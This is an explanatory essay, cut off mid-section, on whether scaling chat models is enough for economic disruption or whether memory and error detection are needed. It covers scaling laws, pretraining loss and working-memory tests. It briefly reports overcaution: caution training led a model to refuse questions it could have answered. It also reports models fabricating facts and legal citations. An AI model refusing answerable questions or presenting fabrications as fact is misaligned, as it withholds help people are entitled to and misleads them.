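# Are Bigger Chat Models Enough, or Do They Need Memory and Error Detection?

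## The question raised by ChatGPT and the terms it depends on

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is a program that writes replies to questions and requests typed in ordinary language. Such programs, which now include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are called chat models. A chat model is a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text from a vast body of text, and it has been trained further to answer in conversation.

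ChatGPT's release started a disagreement over what would make such models economically disruptive, not just impressive. Some people expected larger models to be enough. Others held that a model of any size will always need a person to supervise it if it cannot retain a record of its work or detect its own mistakes. Much of the disagreement depends on how a chat model works and what "disruptive" means.

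### How a chat model works

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish* (Pike, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a quick brown fox that stops after "jumped over the", where the likely next token is "lazy". The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the result. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 repetitions of this loop, and no step checks the text against facts about the world.

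The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model in the line that led to ChatGPT, has 175 billion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over documents and gradually adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model learns whatever it learns about grammar, law or chemistry because it helps with prediction. Most of the ability that later impressed people in exams seems to come from this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested GPT-4, the larger model that followed ChatGPT's original one, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its conversational training and found about equal performance on average.

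A model fresh from pretraining is awkward to use because it may continue a question with the sort of text that would surround it on a website. Conversational fine-tuning addresses this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a model closely related to ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and a separate "reward model" learned from those rankings to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model's weights so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. OpenAI (2022) used the same method for ChatGPT, with dialogues in which human trainers wrote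 both sides.

Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. This is evidence against relying on size alone, since a different kind of training did more for users than a hundredfold difference in scale. But the gain was mainly in following instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues report that even their tuned models made up facts and failed to spot false premises.

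Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists as a limitation that GPT-4, like its predecessors, "does not learn from experience". Anything a user tells the model can therefore affect it only as part of its input text. The context window limits the length of that text, including the model's own earlier output. In early 2023 Pike put GPT-3's window at 4,000 tokens, about 3,000 words. A chat feels continuous because the software feeds the earlier turns back into the model with every new message. According to *Conversation state*, an OpenAI guide for developers, OpenAI charges programmers for those earlier turns as input each time.

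Suppose that in December 2022 a user tells ChatGPT that she hates appointments on Wednesdays and asks when to see the dentist. It suggests Tuesday. She asks for an alternative and it offers Thursday, because her remark about Wednesdays is still in the text the model receives. The next morning she opens a new conversation and asks for a good day for a haircut, and ChatGPT suggests Wednesday. The model's weights have not changed overnight, but the text now contains only her question about the haircut. OpenAI may well have stored the old transcript, but no software adds it to the new text. The same failure could occur within a single long conversation, because the oldest text drops out when the context window is full.

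This example is now historical. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory across conversations, beginning in February of that year. In April 2025, OpenAI extended the feature to draw on all of a user's past chats. By June 2026, an OpenAI help page also listed files and connected email among the possible sources of a personalised answer. The 2024 version left the model's weights unchanged. Willison (2024) found that it saved short notes and inserted them into the text that the model received at the start of later conversations.

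### What people saw in the first months

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within days of its release, according to a post from the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. By February 2023 it had 100 million users. The post, which Communications of the ACM republished, called ChatGPT no more intelligent than earlier versions of GPT-3 and prone to the same kinds of mistakes. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a notice from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took much the same view but acknowledged that the new model wrote with more finesse, detail and coherence.

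ChatGPT was a real improvement on InstructGPT. OpenAI's launch post compared their responses to a request to describe Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then went along with the fictional premise. Results like these so impressed some observers that they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with at least human ability in all areas, had already been achieved. *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* cited test results, including an SAT score in the 52nd percentile, to argue that AI had overtaken the average human. One reader replied that ChatGPT had made errors every time it was asked to explain how to add 237 and 465.

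ChatGPT unsettled people because its wrong answers read just like its right ones. In *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2023) reports that ChatGPT wrongly named him as a co-founder of OpenAI. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) attributed the problem to the lack of any standard for accuracy. OpenAI explained that it was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth on which to base rewards, and training for caution made the model refuse questions it could have answered. Imitating human answers was also a problem, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the examples come from human trainers who know different things. A model trained on these examples can learn to answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

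In February 2023, Fortune reported that some companies were already replacing workers with ChatGPT, despite warnings against relying on it for "anything important". That June, it reported that lawyers had told a New York judge they had not understood that ChatGPT could fabricate the cases they had cited. Fabrication has since become rarer, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole series of models, still describes it as a fundamental challenge.

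### What would count as disruptively useful

A chat model is disruptively useful if it can take over whole pieces of work at a cost low enough, including supervision, to change how the work is organised and who does it. Supervision means the human labour of instructing the model, checking its output, and fixing or redoing what is wrong.

A little algebra shows why supervision belongs in the definition. Let *h* be the hours a person needs to do the piece of work unaided. With the model, the person spends *i* hours giving instructions and *k* hours checking, and in a fraction *p* of cases a further *r* hours on repair. Write *w* for the hourly wage, *c* for the cost of running the model, and *L* for the expected damage from mistakes that nobody catches. The model saves money when

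*c* + *w*(*i* + *k* + *pr*) + *L* < *wh*.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so *p* falls, but the checking time *k* may not. If one answer in fifty is wrong and nothing marks which one, a careful person still reads all fifty. The instruction time *i* also stays high if every job begins with the same explanations. Error detection and memory affect the economics through *k* and *i* respectively. However, Goertzel, a critic of the technology, points out that if mistakes become rare enough, people can use the output unchecked wherever the stakes are low. In the formula, *L* is then small enough to tolerate.

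High test scores do not establish any of this. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, up from around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Yet the *GPT-4 Technical Report* rates the model below humans in many real-world situations, and in the same tests GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles. Goertzel explains that exams can mislead because people who score well tend to have other abilities that nobody tested, and there is no reason to assume the same correlation in a machine built very differently.

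Popularity is even weaker evidence. In a 2023 piece for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper point out that InstructGPT was the same basic technology as ChatGPT but had interested mostly researchers. ChatGPT drew 100 million people essentially through presentation, ease of use and marketing.

Speeding up a worker is harder to distinguish from disruption, because a model can satisfy the inequality while the same person still handles every piece of work. Three cases help to show the difference.

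A lawyer might use a chat model to draft a brief but still choose the argument, read the draft, look up every citation and sign. If she used to write her own drafts, the model has made her faster and the work is still hers. Colorado Lawyer's *Who Can Write a Better Brief* (2023) instead compared chat AI with a recent law school graduate. If a graduate used to write the draft for her to review, the draft was already a whole piece of work, and the model has taken it over if its draft takes the same effort to review. A sensible rule is to count as a "piece" whatever one person used to hand to another. The fabricated citations of 2023 show how such a takeover can fail, because the lawyer must confirm that each case exists, which a graduate's draft would seldom require.

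Suppose an agent, a model that acts in a series of steps towards a goal, handles customer-support tickets. A person needs 10 minutes per ticket, so 100 tickets take 1,000 minutes. If an employee spends 4 minutes reading each of the agent's replies and redoes 15 of them, the total is 550 minutes. This saves a lot of time, but a person still checks every ticket. Now suppose the agent closes 70 tickets alone and passes on 30, and the employee does those 30 and spot-checks 10 of the rest. The total drops to 340 minutes, and the employee's job changes to handling hard cases and auditing. These figures are invented, but the two arrangements would still differ if the figures changed. The second meets the definition, as long as the 60 tickets nobody reads don't leave too many customers angry. It requires no general intelligence and little memory beyond the customer's file, but it does require a reliable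 way to identify the 30 tickets the agent should not close.

Replacing an employee requires much more. In June 2023 Fortune quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling AI tools very good at tasks, under a headline that described them as terrible at whole jobs "for now". Steve Newman, an engineer at the start-up whose product became Google Docs, tried to explain the gap between tasks and jobs. In *I'm a Senior Software Engineer* he goes through tasks from his own career and asks which abilities a machine would need for them. In *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, written when GPT-4 was current, he compares a new hire with a colleague of ten years' standing. Even with equal experience elsewhere, the new hire needs far more explanation and time for questions, and Newman attributes the whole difference to what the veteran remembers. A machine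 that replaced the veteran would certainly be disruptively useful, but the ticket agent shows that a machine can be disruptively useful with much less ability.

### What arguments about general intelligence can settle

Much of the early debate was about AGI, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to disruptive usefulness. In the discussion under *2022 was the year AGI arrived*, one commenter attributed to the forecasters Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra a threshold of software that beats a remote human worker at any relevant task while running on hardware that costs $10 an hour. This is an economic test because it sets a price. It is also far stricter than disruptive usefulness, because the software must win at any relevant task, while a system could be disruptive in a single occupation.

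A proof that larger models will fall short of AGI would therefore leave the economic question open. Goertzel is sure that they will fall short, yet in the same essay he expects ChatGPT to be much more useful commercially if it stops fabricating. An argument that larger models *will* reach AGI is more relevant to the economic question, but only if it includes the cost of getting there. Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives a deliberately silly example. With enough data, a lookup table that stores all its training text would predict text to any desired accuracy, but nobody could ever build one big enough. Showing that larger models would eventually succeed is therefore not enough for AGI, and is even less adequate for a notion defined partly by cost.

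Claims about AGI are most relevant to employment when they identify a particular missing ability that some real job needs. Newman imagines planning for a visit from a cable technician. Halfway through, the planner remembers, without trying to, that the last technician had trouble parking, so he asks his wife to take the car to work. Newman presents this kind of recall as an obstacle to AGI, but any office assistant ordinarily needs it too. Skalse takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor the argument that thought requires representations that combine as the parts of a sentence do, and that neural networks lack them. Even if this is right, it has no bearing on employment until someone names the jobs at which such a network must fail.

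### Three positions

Those who think **larger models suffice** expect broadly the same pretraining method, with more parameters, data and computing power, to supply whatever is missing. Scaling laws are the measured links between a model's size and its performance. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) names Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei among the leaders who credit these laws with setting the field on this course.

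Some people expect memory and error checks to come from **software built around the model**, called a harness, which feeds the model text, stores its notes, calls tools and decides when to run it again. Planned Obsolescence calls the work of building this software "schlep" and predicted that it would bring major economic change within a decade, even if nobody ever trained a model larger than GPT-4.

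Those who think **the model's own design must change** consider notes and databases too crude. Newman wants long-term memory built into the network and its training, while Goertzel would keep language models only as one component of a different kind of system.

People can hold more than one of these views. Cotra and Piper expected scale and schlep to reinforce each other, and they admitted that Auto-GPT, a well-known 2023 harness that repeatedly prompted a model towards a goal, was unreliable and slow to move from research to work. Builders of harnesses disagree more sharply with those who want a new design. Newman doubted that a search for similar text could find the parking problem when the question was about cable television. He also thought that a model can use an external store only as well as its developers have trained it to, and that training it to do so for every kind of work would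 itself require a breakthrough.

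## The argument that larger models are enough

The case for larger models starts from scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), at the AI company DeepMind, derived the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

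*L* is the loss, the error that pretraining reduces. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and *L* is the average over all the tokens in a test text. The loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it gave each a probability of one half.

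*N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the error that would remain in any model, because a phrase like "I really like" has many reasonable continuations and nobody could always guess the right one. The term with *N* is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra error from limited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

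The paper's own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.9367. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the second term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.19, and the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.91. The new loss is 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 = 1.8138. Training computation rises roughly with *N* times *D*, so a hundred times the computation cuts the total loss by about 6% and the part above the 1.69 floor by about half. Another tenfold increase in parameters and text lowers the loss only to about 1.75.

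A 6% reduction makes a small difference for a single token, raising the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the correct token from 14.4% to 16.3%. These differences multiply along a text, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model assigns the actual wording about 200,000 times as much probability as the smaller one.

### What a lower loss leaves open

The formula predicts how much error will disappear, but not which errors. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or depend on common knowledge. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the result of a piece of reasoning, and that a new model gives the correct result a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 10%. The new model usually gets this reasoning right, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0002, less than a five-hundredth of the drop in the Chinchilla calculation. A slight improvement in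 guessing common words would hide the change.

A model could lower its loss considerably by learning more names and dates without getting better at any job. Working out whether a larger model will be able to draft a contract therefore requires a further argument that connects prediction with ability.

### Skalse's reconstruction and Branwen's positive case

Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (early 2023) sets out one version of this argument in order to criticise it. The first premise is that next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that could solve it could solve every other problem in AI. Any question can be written as a text for the model to continue, and many researchers think that answering questions as well as a human requires all of human intelligence. The second premise is that prediction improves smoothly with parameters, data and training time,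 towards a limit at least as good as human performance. If both premises are true, enough scaling leads to AGI.

Skalse points out that this version cannot be right, because even GPT-1 was better than people at guessing the next word, and it evidently did not give human-level answers. He offers two ways to fix the argument. One is that a model near the limit of prediction would have developed internal machinery for most intelligent tasks, though somebody might have to extract it. The other is that the limit is so far above human prediction that a model near it could do the tasks just by being asked.

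The essayist Gwern Branwen gave a reason to believe that larger models are enough. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022) argues that models first learn whatever reduces their loss the most. Facts reduce the loss a lot, so a model memorises an enormous number of them first. Correct reasoning only occasionally helps to predict the next token, so a model learns it later. If this is right, a small model's failures are weak evidence about a large one, because the errors that remain after a model learns the facts are the ones that reasoning would remove.

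The rest of his case is historical. When OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, many researchers scoffed because the model was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor but brought only moderate gains in test scores. Two years later they called the same results obvious. Researchers had also spent years on automatic searches for better network designs, which Branwen thought wasted computation that could have gone into enlarging a standard design. Others had the right ideas but lacked the data and computing power to make them work. Branwen wrote that "the curves have not bent," meaning that performance was still improving predictably as models grew.

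His forecasts from 2022 have a mixed record. He suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance, and he expected large gains from having models write out an inner monologue. Both forecasts look good in hindsight. He also expected scale to lead naturally to continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience during use. He later added a note conceding that nobody yet uses it in practice, though he thinks research still supports the idea.

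### Does predicting text require every skill?

People have often wrongly assumed that a machine needs one ability in order to have another. Skalse gives the example of chess, where searching through possible moves was enough, though many had thought a machine would need abstract ideas such as control of the centre. A language model might likewise predict text using a vast collection of shallow rules of thumb, without anything resembling a scientist's reasoning. He compares such a model to a random forest, a method that combines many simple decision trees. A huge random forest trained on GPT-3's text would also keep improving with more data, but few people expect one to become generally intelligent.

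A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that much text on the internet records people reasoning, and that a good way to predict it is to reason. Even with the words scrambled, a model given "= 32 44 +" has to add or subtract to make a good guess at the missing number. The commenter also saw no reason why a massive collection of simple rules could not amount to intelligence.

The evidence available in early 2023 was mixed. GPT-3 could play decent chess but could not find its way through a maze of about five locations described in words, which suggests that it had memorised chess rather than learned a general method of search. But researchers could edit a language model so that it consistently treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. This suggests that the model drew on a stored fact, since it had no memorised sentences placing the tower in Rome. Skalse considered the question undecided.

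The argument's premise requires prediction to teach every general skill. Prediction clearly teaches some, but nobody has shown that it teaches all of them. This matters more for a claim about AGI than for a claim about a model that only has to handle customer tickets.

### Would the objections also deny humans intelligence?

Several of the objections concern what neural networks are. Fodor's is that they lack sentence-like representations. Another is that networks are like fixed electrical circuits, whereas intelligence needs something like a computer program, which can apply one operation to any value of a variable. A third is that networks memorise without understanding.

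The same commenter replied that all of these arguments would also show that humans are not intelligent. Firing neurons look no more like grammar than matrix multiplication does. A brain is finite and wired in a particular way, so one could call it a circuit too. People who find their way easily in three dimensions would struggle in ten, so by the same standard they have only memorised some tricks for three. The commenter's rule was to give no weight to an argument that leads to false conclusions about humans. Brains and networks may well differ in an important way, but these arguments do not identify the difference.

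Skalse answered that a brain does not start blank and does not learn by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights used in pretraining. Evolution may have built the right representations into it. He agreed that a network could contain such representations but doubted that training would find them without examples of nearly every case. For example, a simple type of network trained to copy only odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones.

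The commenter's reply refutes any claim that a machine made of simple units cannot think, but it leaves open how much data the machine needs. People learn to reason from far less text than GPT-3 was trained on. An inefficient learner can still become very capable, but somebody has to find the text and pay for the training.

### Is the rate of improvement practical?

Skalse's impossibly large lookup table satisfies the argument's premises just as well as a language model does. The argument therefore also needs the premise that language models reach the required level with an amount of data and computation that people can supply.

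In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord calculates how quickly the resources needed to make a model more accurate grow. He uses OpenAI's original scaling laws from 2020, in which halving the loss from 6 to 3 required a million times as much computation. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the computation required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, the training text as the eleventh and the number of parameters as the thirteenth. Powers in computer science are rarely higher than 3, and Ord notes that few people would call a problem tractable if its requirements grew this steeply.

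The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues looks more favorable to scaling than the 2020 law, since a hundredfold increase in computation halves the part of the loss above the floor. The two differ mostly because the 2020 law has no floor and treats all error as removable. With a floor of 1.69, no amount of scaling could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94. Returns diminish steeply under both formulas.

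Ord also acknowledges that people could easily see the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step increased the computation used by a factor of about 70. In 2025 he estimated that training computation was growing fourfold each year, while better algorithms were cutting the amount needed to a third. Together, these increased effective computation about twelvefold each year. Costs grew faster than quality, but a company could still profit if a model's value grew faster than its cost.

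Skalse's second worry was that a trend may end. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used, but that doesn't mean a big enough ladder could reach the Moon. Some AI methods have also succeeded at first and then gone no further. Decision trees can classify 45% of the pictures in a standard image test correctly, but they cannot reach 99%. The search methods that beat every human at chess did not do the same at Go. These cases show that a straight line on a graph doesn't prove the trend will continue. They don't help us estimate where language models will stop, though, and we don't know what would stop them, as we do with a ladder.

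The supply of text is a more definite limit. According to Skalse, developers in early 2023 were not far from using all the text in existence. Under the formula, if Chinchilla's training text stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and its parameters grew without limit, the loss would fall only to 1.69 + 0.1632, or about 1.85. A model just ten times Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times the text, would do better, at 1.81. Making models larger therefore helps little without more data or a better way of learning from it.

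### Patel's assessment in December 2023

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presents the dispute as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic begins with the shortage of text. By the Skeptic's rough extrapolation, training a model that could write a scientific paper would take about 10^35 arithmetic operations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. Reusing text and adding pictures would help, but not by a factor of 100,000.

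The Believer answers that models can generate their own training data. Once a model solves a difficult problem 1% of the time, developers can reward those successes until it solves the problem 10% of the time, then 90%. The Skeptic replies that nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities. This exchange foreshadowed reasoning training, which rewards models for reaching checkable answers after writing out their steps.

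The Skeptic and the Believer also disagree about whether lower loss has brought general ability. The Skeptic dismisses popular benchmarks as trivia, with questions such as who was president when Bill Clinton was born. On SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved 1.7% and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated five times as much computation as GPT-4 but performed about the same. The Believer blames Google's weaker algorithms, and asks why models that have already passed so many barriers should stop exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning. Using 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 would still cost less than 1% of world GDP.

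Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right about language models and anything like them. Because the 70% estimate includes gains from algorithms and hardware, it is not a forecast that larger models alone will be enough. He also thought the models would never get near the limits of the scaling curves without self-generated data.

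### Capability rose while pretraining stood still

Models have improved greatly since then. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's page *GPT-5 mini* gives this small OpenAI model a score of 146, which ranked fifth of 136 models when it came out in August 2025. By late 2026 it was tied for 91st of 242, and the best score was 173. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5 mini scores 12% and the best model scores 100%.

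Outsiders could only guess how much of this came from better prediction until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models after pretraining. OpenAI measured it on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training, so the values cannot be compared with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91.

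Very little then happened for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes how close GPT-5.2 was to GPT-4 and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar comparison in December 2026, using Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

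| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher, so larger-scale pretraining did bring some improvement. But o1 and o3, which had reasoning training, scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses.

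This counts against the view that prediction alone drives ability. It is weaker evidence that larger models had stopped working, because companies mostly did not build them. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites press accounts that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4 had improved much less than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Larger models might still have worked, but they were a poor use of money at the time. The same article describes a financial motive for moving abilities into smaller models, since Anthropic charged $75 per million tokens of output from its largest model and $15 for its medium one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies lacked the computing power to enlarge pretraining and still run their other experiments. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, according to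 an Epoch AI article on why that model took less computation to train than GPT-4.5.

Some recent progress has needed surprisingly little computation. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That is less than five times Ord's figure for GPT-4, a model from early 2023.

The ECI's timing fits this account. The best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that several things changed within the same few months, including an increase in the computation models used to answer. One of its four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks of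 that kind. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger adds that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, as one would expect if each company had adopted large-scale reasoning training at a different time.

### Pretraining since early 2026

OpenAI's curve then became much steeper. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the published data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

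OpenAI connects this fall in loss with new abilities. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. This roughly fits Branwen's argument, in which difficult reasoning arrives late and results from better prediction. But the company admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and says it does not know what will appear at 0.7. It also acknowledges that writing out reasoning steps greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Lower loss and written reasoning may both have contributed much to the mathematics results, and their contributions cannot be separated using the loss curve.

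It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to scale, because the graph plots loss against date. Raschka takes it as proof that pretraining has not hit a plateau, but would still like to see loss plotted against the computation used, as a test of the scaling law requires. OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), forum user gw writes that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of computing power available. If so, the steep fall is a period of catching up and may not last.

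The measurement could also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. He doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI held back only a small amount of code for the test. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the graph may not correct for that.

METR found that capability at Anthropic had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought that AI's help with research might account for most of the speed-up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength after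 pretraining, though it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a good test of whether better prediction makes a model more useful. Mowshowitz called the improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 a huge leap. After trying the model, he judged that it had the intelligence but had regressed in many forms of usefulness, and he kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5. Kelsey Piper thought Astra was the clear winner on writing tasks. Willison (2026) described the early reaction as mixed, with scores slightly below those of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks and some complaints about confusing communication.

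One of those complaints came from Theo Browne, who tried the model before its release. He asked it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds. It managed many subordinate agents well, but after two hours it stopped to ask him which of two internally named video files a reviewer should write to, which he had no way of knowing. These complaints are first impressions from a few heavy users, and a later update could fix the fault. But Browne still had to be there to answer questions, and the model's lower loss had not prevented it from asking one he couldn't answer.

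## Working memory: what a model can hold in mind during a task

Many people who doubt that scale is enough think chat models lack memory. The kind that matters most within a single task is working memory, which people use to calculate a tip or plan a few moves ahead in chess. Psychologists define it as a small, temporary store of information combined with the ability to process and update that information. They group it with attentional control, which lets people ignore distractions, and cognitive flexibility, which lets them adapt when the rules change.

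*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) describes a theory that control also limits storage. On this theory, people can hold only a few items in mind because they cannot keep their attention on more when something interferes.

### How far the context window resembles it

A model's context window holds far more than human working memory. People can typically repeat about seven digits in order and five in reverse. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, and the researchers found no upper limit. Context windows have also grown since GPT-3's 4,000 tokens, and by September 2026 OpenAI was testing models on texts of up to a million tokens.

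This comparison makes the models look better than it should, though. A person in a digit test hears each number once and must remember it, but a model still has the digits in its input text. A fairer comparison would be with someone reading the digits off a page.

A context window least resembles human working memory when information has to be updated. A person who learns that a party will have 55 guests and not 40 can stop thinking about 40. In a context window, the old number stays wherever it appeared, perhaps in a dozen places, and the new one is added at the end. The model can write a correction, but it cannot delete the original. Mistaken calculations and abandoned plans accumulate in the same way.

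Software around the model can clear some of this away by cutting the oldest text, which may include something important, or by replacing it with a summary, which developers call compaction. A summary loses details too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) acknowledges that compaction can leave out why an attempted repair to a program failed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can therefore keep separate notes and search the earlier text.

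### Written steps as scratch paper

A model can also use the window to store its intermediate results. Suppose a user asks for 347 × 286 and wants only the answer, 99,242. The model has to write the leading digits first, but they depend on the whole calculation. Multiplying 347 by 200 and by 80 and adding the results gives 97,160, so even the second digit is wrong until the model accounts for the remaining 347 × 6. The network performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token, and it has to fit all this work into the few tokens of the answer.

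If the model writes out its steps, the problem becomes much easier:

- 347 × 200 = 69,400
- 347 × 80 = 27,760
- 347 × 6 = 2,082
- 69,400 + 27,760 = 97,160
- 97,160 + 2,082 = 99,242

When a model writes out its steps, each step requires only a small calculation, and the model can use the text as scratch paper, rereading earlier results when it needs them. Models trained to reason write out these steps without being asked.

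A model's written steps preserve its mistakes too. If it mistakenly writes 27,660 on the second line but does everything else correctly, it gets 99,142. The steps also take up space and cost money. Better models seem to need fewer of them. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### ChatGPT on the n-back task

Gong and colleagues gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) the n-back task, a standard psychological test. The model receives letters one at a time and has to respond whenever the current letter matches the one *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, for example, the model should respond at the second Z in the sequence Z, X, Z. For each *n* from 1 to 3, the researchers ran 50 blocks of 24 letters, with 8 matches in each block.

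They scored the model mainly by its sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of matches the model caught, and *F* is the share of non-matches it reported as matches. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Random responses give a *d*′ of 0, and an *H* of 69% with an *F* of 31% gives about 1. The researchers defined a model's capacity as the *n* at which *d*′ drops to around 1. ChatGPT's capacity was about 3, and human performance also typically drops sharply at 3.

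Gong and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a fundamental constraint of the model's architecture, but their results give reasons to doubt that the constraint was storage. A block of 24 letters fills only a tiny part of the context window, so the right letter was available and the model failed to pick it out. Adding meaningless symbols for it to ignore made it perform worse. In a version that used grid positions, it did better on larger grids, perhaps because successive positions interfered less with each other. GPT-4 also did far better than ChatGPT, although the researchers did not look for its limit because testing it was expensive.

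Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped on the grids but left the capacity for letters at about 3. The letter task was a poor test of whether written reasoning helps, because its prompt told the model to give its reasoning *after* its answer, so the written steps could help with later letters but not with the current one.

### Large spans and weak control

De Langis and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tried 30 versions of the instructions, since small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. In the operation span test, the model checks a sum, gets a number to remember, and repeats this several times before recalling all the numbers. In the reading span test, it judges whether sentences make sense and remembers words instead of numbers.

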